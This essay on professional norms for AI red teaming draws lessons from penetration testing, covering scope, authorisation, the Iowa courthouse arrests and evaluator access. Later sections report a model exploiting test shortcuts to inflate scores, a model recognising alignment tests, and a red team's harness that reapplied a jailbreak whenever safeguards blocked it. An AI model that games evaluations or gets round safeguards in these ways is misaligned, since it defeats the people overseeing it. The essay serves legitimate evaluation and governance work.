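# Professional norms for AI red teaming and what they can take from penetration testing

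## Penetration testing, AI red teaming and the case for borrowing

A penetration test is an authorised attack on a computer system, carried out within an agreed scope and time to find flaws before others do. In *CHECK penetration testing*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) describes it as a way to gain assurance in a system "by attempting to breach some, or all, of that system's security". AI red teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI model or system behave harmfully or break its maker's rules, in order to study and reduce such failures. Much of the work goes into finding jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Safeguards include refusal training, filters, monitoring and account controls. The stakes are highest with frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time.

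Penetration testers have had several decades, and AI red teamers a few years, to work out who may permit an attack, how a client can recognise a competent tester, and what should happen to a flaw once someone finds it. In *AI Red Teaming* (2024), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) advised experts on AI evaluation to "avoid reinventing the wheel" and to learn from software testing. A 2025 position paper, mostly by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, went further and argued for treating AI red teaming as a branch of cybersecurity red teaming. Whether that would work depends on what penetration testing's norms are based on.

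### From tiger teams to a profession

Organisations staged attacks on their own side before computer security existed. In the 1950s, the US Strategic Air Command sent teams to break into its own bases with forged orders and stolen passes. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Penetration Team … SAC's Saboteurs*, the team leader first phoned the base commander with a code name and a number to call, so that enemy agents could not pose as a test team, but the guards were not told. The phone call was an early form of authorisation, which separates a test from a crime and must come from someone with the legal power to give it.

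Computer break-ins became a worry in the 1960s with time-sharing, which let several people use one machine at once from separate terminals. According to *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997), the problem became clear in 1967. By then the Rand Corporation, a research organisation, had already run penetration studies of early time-sharing systems for the US government. In 1972 a panel under the consultant James P. Anderson told the Air Force that "tiger teams" had succeeded every time they tried to get round an existing system's controls. The panel thought patching the holes would be difficult, expensive and probably futile. It proposed an $8 million research programme, with security built into a small core of the operating system. At this stage, people used successful break-ins mainly to argue that systems should be redesigned.

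The commercial profession grew out of the less respectable hacker scene of the 1990s, which Goerzen and Coleman describe in *From subversives to CEOs*. Many of these hackers published full details of software flaws on Bugtraq, a mailing list that Scott Chasin founded in 1993. Publication pushed vendors to fix their products and let hackers present themselves as researchers with a public purpose. In 1997 Microsoft denied that a tool for extracting Windows passwords exposed any security flaw, but by 2002 Bill Gates had declared security the company's highest priority, and Microsoft went on to hire some of its former enemies. IBM was already selling penetration tests to its top customers by 2001, when one of its executives told eWeek, "We will break into their company for a fee" (*Big Blue Hacker for Hire*).

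Much of the demand for penetration tests then came from rules. *Penetration testing* (2004), a briefing from the British education-technology body Jisc, noted that organisations increasingly bought tests to comply with standards for processing payments or connecting to public-sector networks. The payment card industry's security standard requires a test at least once a year, and the NCSC runs the CHECK scheme for companies that test British government systems.

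Penetration testing has norms for before, during and after an attack. Rules of engagement are a written agreement on who may attack what, how and when, and when they must stop. A safe harbour is a promise or law that protects good-faith testers from legal action or account bans if they keep to stated conditions. Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw privately to those who can fix it, then publishing it after an agreed or announced period. Certification attests that a person, firm or product meets a standard, while accreditation attests that a body is fit to certify or assess. In a threat-led test, testers attack an organisation's live systems by imitating attackers known to threaten it, and a public authority oversees the test.

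Penetration testing is messier in practice than this vocabulary suggests. In *The Simulated Security Assessment Ecosystem*, Knowles, Baron and McGarr (2016) drew on interviews with 54 testers, clients and members of coordinating bodies, mostly in Britain. They found the market's failures in scoping and reporting, the first and last stages of an engagement. Clients often could not tell one provider's service from another's, and one provider complained that clients were "just looking for a tick in the box". Anyone proposing to apply penetration testing norms to AI red teaming should probably take these problems into account.

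### How AI testing took over the name

According to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), by the 1960s the US military was using "red team" for people who modelled Soviet behaviour against a "blue team" that represented the United States. Cybersecurity adopted the term, and AI later borrowed it from there. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) recommended red teaming for AI and noted that systematic stress-testing of real-world AI systems had only just begun. In 2023 the White House co-hosted a contest at the hacker conference DEF CON, where thousands of people signed up to try to make eight language models misbehave, for instance by revealing a fake credit card number.

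That contest did a lot to establish the popular idea that red teaming means typing clever prompts. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, objected in 2023 that this definition leaves out attacks such as stealing a model or poisoning its training data. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) observes that automated attacks blur the line between red teaming and benchmarking, in which evaluators ask every model a standard set of questions. Microsoft's AI red team insists in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) that the two are different.

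Red teams can adapt to the system they are testing, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts as their key advantage over benchmarks. But the report also cites doubts about whether their results are reproducible. Results vary with the make-up of the team, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the tools the model can use. CSET (2025) reported that participants in a December 2024 workshop acknowledged that the field had no best practices for red teaming.

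### Neighbouring practices

Several other activities look much like a penetration test from outside.

| Practice | What happens | What it yields |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vulnerability scan | Automated tools look for known flaws, and a person checks the hits | A ranked list of potential problems |
| Penetration test | People try to exploit flaws within an agreed scope | Which flaws an attacker could use, and how far they lead |
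| Red-team exercise in cybersecurity | Attackers work for longer and with more latitude, sometimes tricking staff or entering buildings | How well the organisation withstands a persistent attacker |
| Bug bounty | An organisation offers payment to anyone who reports a qualifying flaw | Whatever outsiders chose to look for and found |
| Audit | An outside party checks systems, practices and claims against a standard | A judgement on whether the organisation meets the standard |
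| Capability evaluation | Evaluators measure what a model can do | An estimate of ability, which may be dangerous ability |

Even within the penetration testing industry, people disagree about what separates a scan from a test. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Penetration Testing Guidance* (2015), written for the payment card industry, puts a scan at seconds or minutes per machine and a test at days or weeks. It adds that running an automated tool alone does not satisfy the requirement for a test. Yet Knowles and colleagues met providers whose default policy was not to exploit the flaws they found, so those providers' tests involved little penetration.

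Audits of AI developers barely existed when the term came into use, so the definition of "audit" is partly a proposal. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) would reserve the word for rigorous third-party work based on deep, secure access to non-public information, which would exclude the work of a red team that only has access to a public chatbot.

Capability evaluation is the practice people most easily mistake for AI red teaming, and CSET found that the terms are often used interchangeably. Capability evaluation measures what a model is able to do, such as whether it knows enough to help someone culture a pathogen, while red teaming tries to extract that help despite the model's safeguards. The difference matters when a red team finds nothing, because a failed jailbreak is some evidence about the safeguards but very little about what the model could do without them.

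How much a clean result proves also depends on how rare the harm is. CSET advises treating red-team results as a snapshot and never as an assurance of safety. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, is more precise. Above a calculable rate of harm, a benchmark of modest size can certify a category of behaviour to a stated standard of evidence, and a clean result then outweighs a single reproduced failure. Below that rate, no fixed benchmark of feasible size is enough. Kaur checked eight evaluation suites and found them adequate for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

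### Who tests frontier models

The developer is the company that builds the model being tested. An evaluator is an outside person, firm, nonprofit or state institute that tests a developer's model, and a tester is a person or firm that carries out penetration tests. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI, sorts AI testing by independence into first-party work by the developer's own staff, second-party work by contractors, and third-party work by independent outsiders.

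Developers usually combine the first two. One developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), lists in-house experts, red-teaming vendors, specialised firms and academics. People who do this work disagree about what it is. In the interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), staff of outsourcing firms described it as a simulated attack to find technical risks, while a risk manager compared it to moderating harmful content in advance.

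Nonprofits such as METR and state bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute also test frontier models. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) treats published red-team results from domestic institutions as one measure of a country's capacity to govern AI. Unpaid researchers test models too, mostly with only public access. *FLARE-AI* argues that policy debates overlook independent evaluators, who are more numerous, have broader coverage and have no conflict of interest. CISA, by contrast, defines AI red teaming as a third-party evaluation, which would exclude Microsoft's team and every other in-house team.

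### The argument for borrowing

Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case for a merger in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*. They call AI red teaming "a domain-specific evolution of cyber red-teaming". Cyber red-team exercises are longer and freer than ordinary penetration tests, but the norms of the two overlap heavily. For rules of engagement, for example, the paper cites the Penetration Testing Execution Standard, a guideline that penetration testers wrote for their own trade.

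Their argument starts from the premise that attackers target the weakest part of a system. A chatbot or a self-driving car consists of one or more models inside many layers of ordinary software. Red teaming means imitating an adversary, and a team that tests only the models, or only the software around them, fails to do that.

Sinha and colleagues say that AI red teamers lack formal procedures, realistic imitation of adversaries, responsible disclosure and mature tools. Cybersecurity fills these gaps with, respectively, rules of engagement, structured threat modelling (a specific account of who would attack, with what goals and resources), coordinated disclosure and shared tool libraries. They expect that extending these to AI will be easier, faster and cheaper than starting from scratch.

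They also think the extension is feasible, because AI systems are increasingly software systems that contain a model, and because security testing has already expanded to cover the internet, cloud services and connected devices. Cyber red teams will have to deal with AI in any case, and AI red teamers have the expertise those teams need.

The evidence for the gap between the communities comes from an earlier literature review by most of the same researchers. It covered 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on cyber red teaming, and recorded which stages of an engagement each reported. None of the AI papers reported a pre-engagement stage, in which the red team and its host agree on goals, scope and rules. None reported scanning, vulnerability analysis or the exploitation of ordinary software either. All of the AI papers, but none of the cyber papers, described an attack on an AI component. *A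 Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) adopts the review's recommendations as a way to move beyond "ad-hoc prompt testing".

The zero for pre-engagement probably overstates the gap. It counts only what papers report, and an academic who attacks a public chatbot has no host to negotiate with. Agreements between developers and the firms they hire would rarely appear in research papers. The clean split between AI and ordinary targets may also partly reflect how the papers were sorted into two literatures. Still, if AI researchers do agree on scope and stopping rules, they do not usually publish them.

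Sinha and colleagues argue that the host should define the scope and the threats of interest, grant reasonable legal protection, and permit publication after a grace period, while the red team should keep within the agreed bounds and report what it finds. To show the problems weak coordination causes, they cite a method for extracting training data from language models. Researchers disclosed it to OpenAI, which patched it, but Google later released models with the same weakness.

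Security teams would also have to change. They traditionally look for harm to the organisation that owns the system, but an AI model can also harm its users or third parties, so Sinha and colleagues advise bringing in psychologists, chemists or virologists when the risk requires it. They also accept that many AI flaws have no known fix. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) also argues for joining the two practices, and counts a red-team scenario as a penetration-test finding when an adversary has a feasible way to influence the system and the resulting behaviour defeats the system's operational objective. For example, an accounting agent paying a forged invoice would qualify, while the same agent giving a rude answer normally would not.

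### The case for separate institutions

Opponents of borrowing hold that AI systems are fundamentally different from software. According to Sinha and colleagues, they want separate bug bounties with their own rules and dedicated centres to coordinate the disclosure of AI flaws. They fear that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. The Cipher Brief's *Why Generative AI Requires a New Security Testing Strategy* similarly argues that red teaming, as security professionals understand it, is inadequate for AI, which needs a broader set of techniques, skills and ideas of what counts as failure. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) would widen the practice further, to seven stages from a system's inception to its retirement, whereas a penetration test can begin only once there is something to attack.

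Sinha and colleagues reply that even if the systems differ in kind, they have the same kinds of vulnerabilities. An adversary takes the easiest route, whichever half of the system it runs through. Safe components can interact to produce an unsafe system, and engineers can build a secure system from insecure components if they use proper controls. Both are reasons to test the system as a whole.

This argument is convincing for attackers who want something from the system, such as data, money or control, but less convincing for harms that involve no intruder. A user who asks a chatbot for help with a weapon and gets it hasn't broken into anything, and when a chatbot gives dangerous advice to someone in distress, there may be no attacker at all. Sinha and colleagues recognise such risks. They concede that with a misaligned model, one that acts against its developer's intentions, "the software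 itself is presented as the adversary", and they draw a parallel with the study of insider threats. Their reply also leaves open whether AI should have a separate disclosure centre, since whole systems could be tested jointly either way.

### Five conditions behind the older norms

A norm that works in one trade may depend on facts that people there take for granted. The norms of penetration testing seem to depend on five such facts. This list is inferred from how the trade operates, and Sinha and colleagues might draw up a different one.

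1. Whoever gives permission owns what the tester attacks. A signature is worth little if the signer had no right to give it. A writer for CSO Magazine (2003) described how a security firm, SPI Dynamics, had simply assumed that the permission was the writer's to give. The testers whom Knowles and colleagues interviewed often discovered other companies' systems, notably mail servers, in the middle of a job, and missing permission from those companies was a common cause of delay.

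2. The parties can say beforehand what counts as failure. The PCI Security Standards Council suggests criteria such as observing restricted data or compromising a domain that privileged users rely on. With these in the rules of engagement, both sides know when the test is over. For AI, CSET lists what it means to "break" a model among the open questions.

3. An examiner can test the skill that the job needs. Employers in the British study valued one American certificate, the Offensive Security Certified Professional, because candidates must pass a rigorous technical examination in a virtual lab. This works to the extent that breaking into a lab machine resembles breaking into a client's. The PCI Security Standards Council warns that certificates alone do not establish competence, and tells clients to look at past engagements as well.

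4. Someone can fix a flaw once a tester has reported it. After a test for the card industry, the client should repair exploitable flaws within a reasonable time, and the tester then checks the repair. Keeping a flaw quiet for a while makes most sense if the delay buys a fix. Anderson's panel doubted in 1972 that patching would get anywhere, so the condition did not obviously hold for software at the start.

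5. Whoever pays for the test loses if it misses something. A company whose tester overlooks a hole may suffer the break-in, which gives it a reason to hire well and to set a wide scope. Penetration testing itself meets this condition only in part. Several clients told Knowles and colleagues that their peers in the British public sector deliberately narrowed the scope of mandatory tests, because the scheme punished them for whatever the testers found. For a client in that position, a test that misses something can look like the better purchase, at least until someone breaks in.

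## Permission and scope in penetration testing

Authorisation separates a penetration test from an offence under computer crime laws, so the client and tester write down what the client permits before the test begins.

Two public documents describe this stage in detail. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), written for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives recommendations for US federal agencies. The Penetration Testing Execution Standard (PTES) covers the preparations in *Pre-engagement Interactions*. Another standard, the Open Source Security Testing Methodology Manual, takes a metrics-driven approach to testing, according to SimeonOnSecurity's *CompTIA PenTest+ (PT0-003)*.

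### Agreeing on the test

The client and the tester first agree on what the tester will attack. Clients often don't know what they need, so PTES supplies questionnaires about why the client wants a test, whether a rule requires it, how many IP addresses it covers, and how far the tester should go after getting into a machine. Some clients resist naming their targets, since a real attacker would have to find them unaided. PTES acknowledges that this would be more realistic but gives priority to the legal risk, because a tester who guesses wrong may break into a hospital or a government agency. Even when the client supplies a list, the tester should check that the client owns everything on it.

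A statement of work sets the tasks, the hours and the end date. It guards against scope creep, where a satisfied client keeps asking for small extras. These extras reduce the tester's profit. They also create a legal problem, because a request made over the phone leaves no record of who permitted what. The Penetration Testing Execution Standard (PTES) therefore recommends that both sides sign a new statement before any additional work starts.

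In PTES, the scope defines what the tester will attack, and the rules of engagement define how. Scarfone and colleagues put both into one document, the rules of engagement, which must also exempt the testers from the organisation's own policies, since these normally forbid anyone to attack its computers. At a minimum, the leader of the test team and a senior manager at the client should sign it.

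Most of the detail in the rules is meant to prevent specific misunderstandings. If the tester may crack passwords, for example, Scarfone and colleagues want the rules to specify whether the tester will capture them from network traffic or copy them from a file. They also want the rules to list forbidden acts, such as creating or changing files, "in a way that leaves no room for interpretation". The rules also give the addresses of the tester's machines, so that the client's administrators can tell the test from a real attack. Under PTES, the client approves in writing any cover story the tester will use to trick staff, because some lures that work best for criminals would be unacceptable in an office. The parties also discuss denial-of-service attacks, which take a system offline, and run any such test on a copy of the live system.

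The authorisation letter is a shorter document for people who have never seen the contract. Scarfone and colleagues suggest a memo of one or two pages that lists the permitted activities and systems and names someone to call. For tests that involve entering buildings, they recommend a signed form that testers can show to guards or police. Testers call this a "get out of jail free" letter. In the equivalent PTES document, the permission to test, the client also acknowledges that testing can crash systems and agrees not to hold the tester liable if it does. Under PTES, testers should not start until the client has signed it.

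### During the attack and afterwards

Many clients want their tests done at night, so testers may need to reach someone outside working hours if something goes wrong. PTES asks for an emergency list with at least two technical contacts at the client and, if the target is a different organisation, two more there. Each contact should preferably be reachable in two ways at any hour. Someone at the target should know the timetable, even if nobody else there knows about the test. Otherwise the security staff may mistake the test for a real attack and wake the whole management or report a breach to outside authorities.

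The rules should also include stop conditions. Scarfone and colleagues ask for written criteria for halting the test and a procedure for restarting it. A tester might halt because the test has damaged something or because they have come across a real intruder. On finding an intruder, the tester should report it at once and leave the affected systems alone while the client responds, though work on other systems can often continue. Throughout the test, the tester logs each command with its time, tool and target. The log helps the client tell the tester's actions from an intruder's, and helps the tester answer accusations of causing damage.

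A successful test may give the tester access to medical records or other private data that the tester should not read. PTES recommends proving access in other ways, such as with a screenshot of a database's structure and file permissions. It compares this to showing that a vault door was open without taking the money. The tester's findings are also sensitive, since an attacker could use them to decide where to start, so both documents require encryption and secure deletion. PTES makes one exception to the client's control over the data. Testers who find illegal material, such as child sexual abuse images, should notify the police before the client, and should not take the client's direction on how to handle it.

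The tester reports critical flaws immediately and the rest in a final report. Scarfone and colleagues say the report should include a remedy for each flaw and an analysis of its root cause. A missing software update, for example, may result from a bad process for installing updates. The tester can check the client's repairs only by repeating the original test exactly. PTES advises setting a deadline for this retest in the contract, because testers who promise a retest to win the work may otherwise wait indefinitely to be paid.

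### A short invented scope

Suppose that Northvale, a fictional British bus company, hires a firm to test its ticket website. The core of the agreement might look like this. (The addresses come from blocks set aside for use as examples.)

| Term | What the parties agree |
| --- | --- |
| Addresses included | 203.0.113.16 to 203.0.113.31, which host the ticket website and customer accounts |
| Addresses excluded | 203.0.113.25, the payroll server; 198.51.100.40, a card-payment system that belongs to a supplier |
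| Permitted methods | Scanning, guessing passwords on six test accounts, and exploiting flaws far enough to read a marker file that Northvale has planted |
| Forbidden methods | Denial of service, changing or deleting records, tricking staff, entering buildings |
| Hours | 22:00 to 05:00 UK time on weeknights, from 1 to 12 March |
| Tester's addresses | 192.0.2.10 and 192.0.2.11 |
| Stop and call | If ticket sales fail, or if the tester sees signs of another intruder; only Northvale's head of security may restart the test |

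On the third night the tester notices that the website sends its receipts through a mail server at 198.51.100.77, which is on neither list. It is safest to treat anything unlisted as out of bounds, so the tester leaves the server alone and asks Northvale who owns it. Later the tester finds a password on the ticket server that appears to open the payroll server. The tester may report the password but may not try it, even though a criminal would.

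### Systems that belong to someone else

Northvale cannot permit an attack on its supplier's payment system because, as PTES puts it, clients "do not speak for their third party providers". According to Scarfone and colleagues, when part of a client's network sits on someone else's, that network's owner usually has to agree to the test plan in writing as well. They take a similar approach to machines that several organisations share.

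The risk varies with the type of provider. A cloud company may store many customers' data on the same physical equipment, so an attack on one customer's system can expose the others. Under PTES, the provider should acknowledge the test, give permission, and name a security contact whom the tester can call about any flaw that might affect other customers. Some cloud companies have their own request forms or schedules for tests.

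An internet service provider may have terms on testing and may block traffic that looks malicious, so the tester reads those terms with the client beforehand. If a web-hosting company hosts the client's website, the tester agrees on scope and timing with that company and looks only for flaws in the website. The client should understand that this leaves out the host's underlying machines, which an attacker might also use to get in.

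Consent is more awkward when a client outsources its security monitoring and wants to test the monitoring company's alertness, because warning the company would spoil the test. PTES accepts not telling the company for that purpose, but its rule of thumb is that testers must notify the company whenever they test equipment it owns. Testers should also find out which country each server is in and check the law there, since they may be held responsible for breaking it.

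If the supplier refuses, the tester can still examine Northvale's side of the connection, but neither the tester nor Northvale will know what happens on the supplier's side.

These procedures assume that the parties can find out who owns what. Trustwave, a security firm that runs thousands of tests a year, reports that clients often argue internally about who owns digital and physical assets. It was commenting on an Iowa case in which an argument over ownership began after midnight on the steps of a courthouse.

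### The Dallas County courthouse

In 2019 the Iowa Judicial Branch hired the security firm Coalfire to test its defences, as it had in 2015. The fullest account of what followed is *Plaintiffs’ Statement of Facts in Resistance to Motion for Summary Judgment*, a court filing by the two testers, DeMercurio and Wynn (2026). The filing is strongly one-sided, but it draws on police body-camera footage and sworn testimony.

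According to the filing, the rules of engagement allowed "physical attacks", such as lockpicking, at three locations, including the Dallas County Courthouse. The testers had to avoid significant damage, such as broken windows. They carried an authorisation letter signed by employees of the state court administration, which did not want local police or security staff to know about the test in advance.

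The permitted hours were less clear. One term limited testing to between 6am and 6pm Mountain time, although Iowa is on Central time. Another allowed physical testing "during the day and evening". DeMercurio and Wynn interpret the permitted hours as 6pm to 6am. They were in the courthouse at about 12:30am Central time (11:30pm Mountain time), which is late to count as evening in either time zone.

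The testers had found a door unlocked, closed it, and then got in by slipping a card past the lock. They set off the alarm and waited for the police. According to the filing, they handed over the letter at 12:41, and a sergeant phoned one of its signatories, who confirmed that it covered the situation. By 12:54 the officers had told the testers they could go.

Sheriff Chad Leonard arrived about three minutes later. He told the testers that "this isn't the Court's property, it's the County's property", and within minutes had his deputies arrest them. Leonard later testified that he had also doubted whether the people named in the letter were really state employees. The filing disputes this because on the recordings he objected only to the state's authority. The sergeant agreed under questioning that this was the sheriff's only argument that night.

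Leonard had some grounds to object, because the county owned the building. He compared the test to a break-in at someone's home or business. DeMercurio and Wynn reply that the state's courts occupied part of the building, that a judge chaired its security committee, and that in 2017 the Iowa Supreme Court had banned weapons from the public areas of courthouses across the state. These facts suggest that the courts had some say over the building's security, but they don't obviously show that the courts could permit strangers to force the lock on a door the courts shared with the county.

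The client also disputed what it had ordered. The Associated Press (2019) reported in September that the court administration denied having commissioned "forced entry into a building", although its contract seemed to outline plans for it. In October the Associated Press (2019) reported that an outside law firm, investigating for the Iowa Supreme Court, had found the contract's language ambiguous and concluded that the parties had misunderstood each other about physical tests after business hours. In a statement covered by KGLO's *Security company issues statement on courthouse break ins*, Coalfire conceded that the two sides had interpreted the scope differently. Even if nobody had questioned the state's authority, the testers might have had trouble proving that their client had agreed to let them enter the building at midnight.

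Prosecutors first charged both men with burglary and possession of burglar's tools. A magistrate who did not know that the courts had hired them raised their bail from $5,000 to $50,000 each. Prosecutors reduced the charges to trespass at the end of October and dropped the case on 30 January 2020, KrebsOnSecurity reported.

The testers sued Dallas County and Leonard for wrongful arrest and defamation. In *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard* (2026), their lawyer, Martin Diaz, announced that the parties had settled on 21 January 2026, with the defendants to pay $600,000 and the testers to drop the suit. In *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026), the testers present the settlement as confirmation that their work was authorised. A settlement cannot establish that, and this one left undecided whether the state could consent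 to a break-in at a county courthouse. The testers also could not get compensation from their client, the Judicial Branch, because, as Diaz notes, the legislature had given it immunity.

A signed letter protects a tester only if the person who signed it had the power to consent. The courts' letter satisfied six officers in Dallas County, and earlier that week a state trooper had checked the testers' authorisation at the Judicial Branch's own building and let them carry on. Only Sheriff Leonard rejected the letter, because he denied that the courts could give permission at all. Clearer terms on hours and lockpicking would have helped in the later dispute between Coalfire and its client, but the testers needed a signature from the county to meet Leonard's objection.

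The standard checklists might not have caught the problem. PTES's questionnaire for physical tests includes a question about whether the building is shared, but the follow-up questions cover the number of floors and which ones the tester may enter, not whether the other occupants or the owner must agree. A tester who applied PTES's advice on cloud hosts to buildings would have asked about their agreement.

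Secrecy made things worse, because the sheriff, who had the strongest objection, first heard of the test when it set off an alarm. After a state senate hearing, the Judicial Branch adopted a policy of notifying local law enforcement before tests, according to Security Today (2020). Tests lose some realism if every deputy knows what to expect. In the 1950s, US Strategic Air Command teams partly avoided this problem by phoning the base commander without telling the guards. Calling only the sheriff would have kept most of the surprise and let him refuse before the test began.

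De Mercurio and Wynn complain that, after the dispute over one building, Iowa enacted restrictions that "dramatically limit proactive security testing".

### What clients leave out

Even when everyone with a claim on the target has agreed to the test, the scope may keep the tester away from the worst problems. Scarfone and colleagues give the example of a payroll database excluded because the organisation considers it too critical for a certain kind of test. Under PTES, testers ask administrators which systems are fragile, meaning prone to crashing, old, or missing security updates. The answers show testers where to be careful and are also a fair guide to where an intruder would succeed. But a client worried about an outage has good reason to put those same machines off limits.

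Other motives for limiting a test are less respectable. Knowles and colleagues heard of public bodies in Britain that narrowed mandatory tests to avoid bad results. Money can also limit a test. Scarfone and colleagues advise organisations short of resources to consider reducing the scope, and PTES warns that testers who charge too little have a reason to do an incomplete job. Unlike threat-led tests, ordinary tests usually have no public authority overseeing these choices.

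Testing a copy of a fragile system avoids some of the danger. But according to Scarfone and colleagues, the copy usually differs somewhat from the live system, so the tester can miss flaws.

Suppose Northvale excluded its payroll server from the test because the server is twelve years old and crashes when scanned. The tester finds nothing serious on the ticket website except the stray password, which Northvale changes, and the retest is clean. Northvale's directors may conclude that the company is secure, although nobody has tested the machine most likely to fail. Listing the exclusions and the reasons for them next to the findings can prevent that mistake, but the directors still won't learn from the report how easily someone could break into the payroll server.

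## Scope when a model's possible harms cannot be listed

A company that commissions a penetration test can list its machines and check which ones the tester skipped. The parties can also name an asset beforehand and agree that the tester succeeds by reaching it. Nobody has a complete list of the harms a general-purpose AI model could cause, because people its developer has never met can ask it about almost anything. The parties to a red-teaming exercise can list the harms that worry them, but they can't know how many they have left out.

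The people at risk are different too. If Northvale excludes its payroll server, most of the consequences fall on Northvale and its staff, but a developer that leaves stalking out of a chatbot test may harm people who never signed the contract and probably don't know it exists.

### Terms that a model test can fix

A scope can still specify much of how a model is tested. The fullest guidance from a developer is OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), which asks evaluators to start from the claim they want to support. The right set-up depends on that claim. A capability claim concerns what a model can do when evaluators try hard to draw out its abilities, so the test should give the model whatever a capable user would give it. A safeguard claim concerns how well the protections resist a given attack. A comparison ranks several systems under equivalent conditions,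 so every system needs the same tasks and budget. OpenAI leaves open how outsiders should test whether a model is misaligned.

Suppose Calder, a fictional developer, hires an evaluator to find out whether its new model would help criminals break into company networks. The core of the scope might look like this.

| Term | What the parties agree |
| --- | --- |
| Claim | The public safeguards stop a skilled criminal, working alone, from getting usable help with network intrusion |
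| Version | The release candidate of 3 March; any later change to the model or its filters requires a retest |
| Safeguards | On for the main test; off for a separate test of what the model can do |
| Tools and software | A command line and an isolated practice network; the evaluator may write its own software to run the model |
| Access | The model's answers, its reasoning traces and the filters' scores |
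| Imitated attacker | One person with five years' experience, $5,000 and no inside information |
| Harm domain | Intrusion into company networks; fraud, weapons and self-harm are outside the test |
| Effort and time | Two red teamers for 20 business days, with up to 100 million tokens (chunks of text that the model reads or writes) per attempt |
| Failure | Working help on any of ten tasks that the parties wrote beforehand, in the judgement of two specialists |

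The exact version tested matters because developers keep changing models and filters until release, and often afterwards. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, Britain's AI Security Institute took six hours to develop a jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request in the test. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration issue in the deployed version kept the institute from verifying the final set-up. It is therefore unclear whether the final safeguards would have stopped the jailbreak.

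OpenAI calls the software around a model its harness, which includes the prompts, tools, memory and retry rules that let the model work through a long task. In the GPT-5.5 test, the institute's red team built a custom harness that wrapped each malicious request in the jailbreak and reapplied it whenever the safeguards blocked a turn. If the scope had allowed only typed prompts, the result might have supported only a claim about resistance to simple attacks.

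The token budget can change a result just as much. In one of the institute's cyber evaluations, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the higher limit. OpenAI says evaluators should report a score that is still rising as a lower bound, and recommends also reporting the expected cost of each success. A model that succeeds once in fifty attempts may still be useful to a criminal if fifty attempts cost less than hiring an expert. But a budget far beyond the attacker's means can make a danger look worse than it is, so the budget has to match that of the attacker being imitated.

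The definition of success also needs care. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from exploiting shortcuts in the tests. When those successes were excluded, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

The guidance comes from OpenAI, which has a stake in how its models are evaluated. OpenAI asks capability evaluators to run at least a baseline test of its models through Codex, its own coding agent. This is a sensible minimum because many users work with Codex, but it also gives OpenAI some influence over the test's design. Public bodies have so far offered less on this subject. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) draws on the work of nine countries and the European Union. It tells evaluators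 to define in advance what they are measuring and to acknowledge what they exclude, but it covers only automated evaluations, mostly of capabilities, and expressly leaves out red teaming and other tests of safeguards.

### How shallow access hides dangers

A false negative occurs when a model has a dangerous capability and the evaluator doesn't find it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains how restrictions on time, model access and information about the model all make false negatives more likely.

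An evaluator can have one of three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, the evaluator sends inputs and reads outputs, sometimes including the model's reasoning. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word, and lets the evaluator fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new data. White-box access lets the evaluator see all the internal calculations and retrain the model more freely.

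An evaluator who has only the public product faces the worst conditions. The product's filters may block answers that the model could give, and rate limits may keep the sample too small for reliable statistics. Black-box access before release is better, particularly if the developer supplies a "helpful-only" version, which has had no training to refuse harmful requests. But no sample can cover all possible inputs, so the result depends heavily on the evaluator's skill at getting answers out of the model. Fine-tuning can bring out harmful behaviour that prompting misses. Some weaknesses are very hard to find from outside, such as backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only in response to a particular trigger. Charnock and colleagues think that an evaluator with black-box access would struggle to find a backdoor even with the full training data.

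Reasoning traces can give an evaluator a reason to doubt a good result that the answers alone would not. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave GPT-5.5 a reason to underperform on purpose, and according to OpenAI the model still answered correctly. But the traces contained clear signs that the model recognised an alignment test in 52% of those samples, and in none of the comparison samples.

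An evaluator who can't see the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) may not be able to tell whether the model failed to answer a dangerous question because it lacked the knowledge or because the developer had instructed it not to answer.

Time is often the tightest limit. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only the obvious problems, because they can't design new tests or repeat those that went wrong. Deeper access can partly make up for limited time. For example, an evaluator who sees the model's probabilities directly needs fewer samples for an equally precise estimate.

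Charnock and colleagues combine these elements into three access levels. The lowest, with black-box access and minimal information, might suit a minor update. They recommend the middle level, with grey-box access and substantial information, for a significant jump in capability, and think developers could provide it now. The highest, with white-box access and comprehensive information, might suit a release decision that depends on the evaluation. They report that outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box methods on any closed model.

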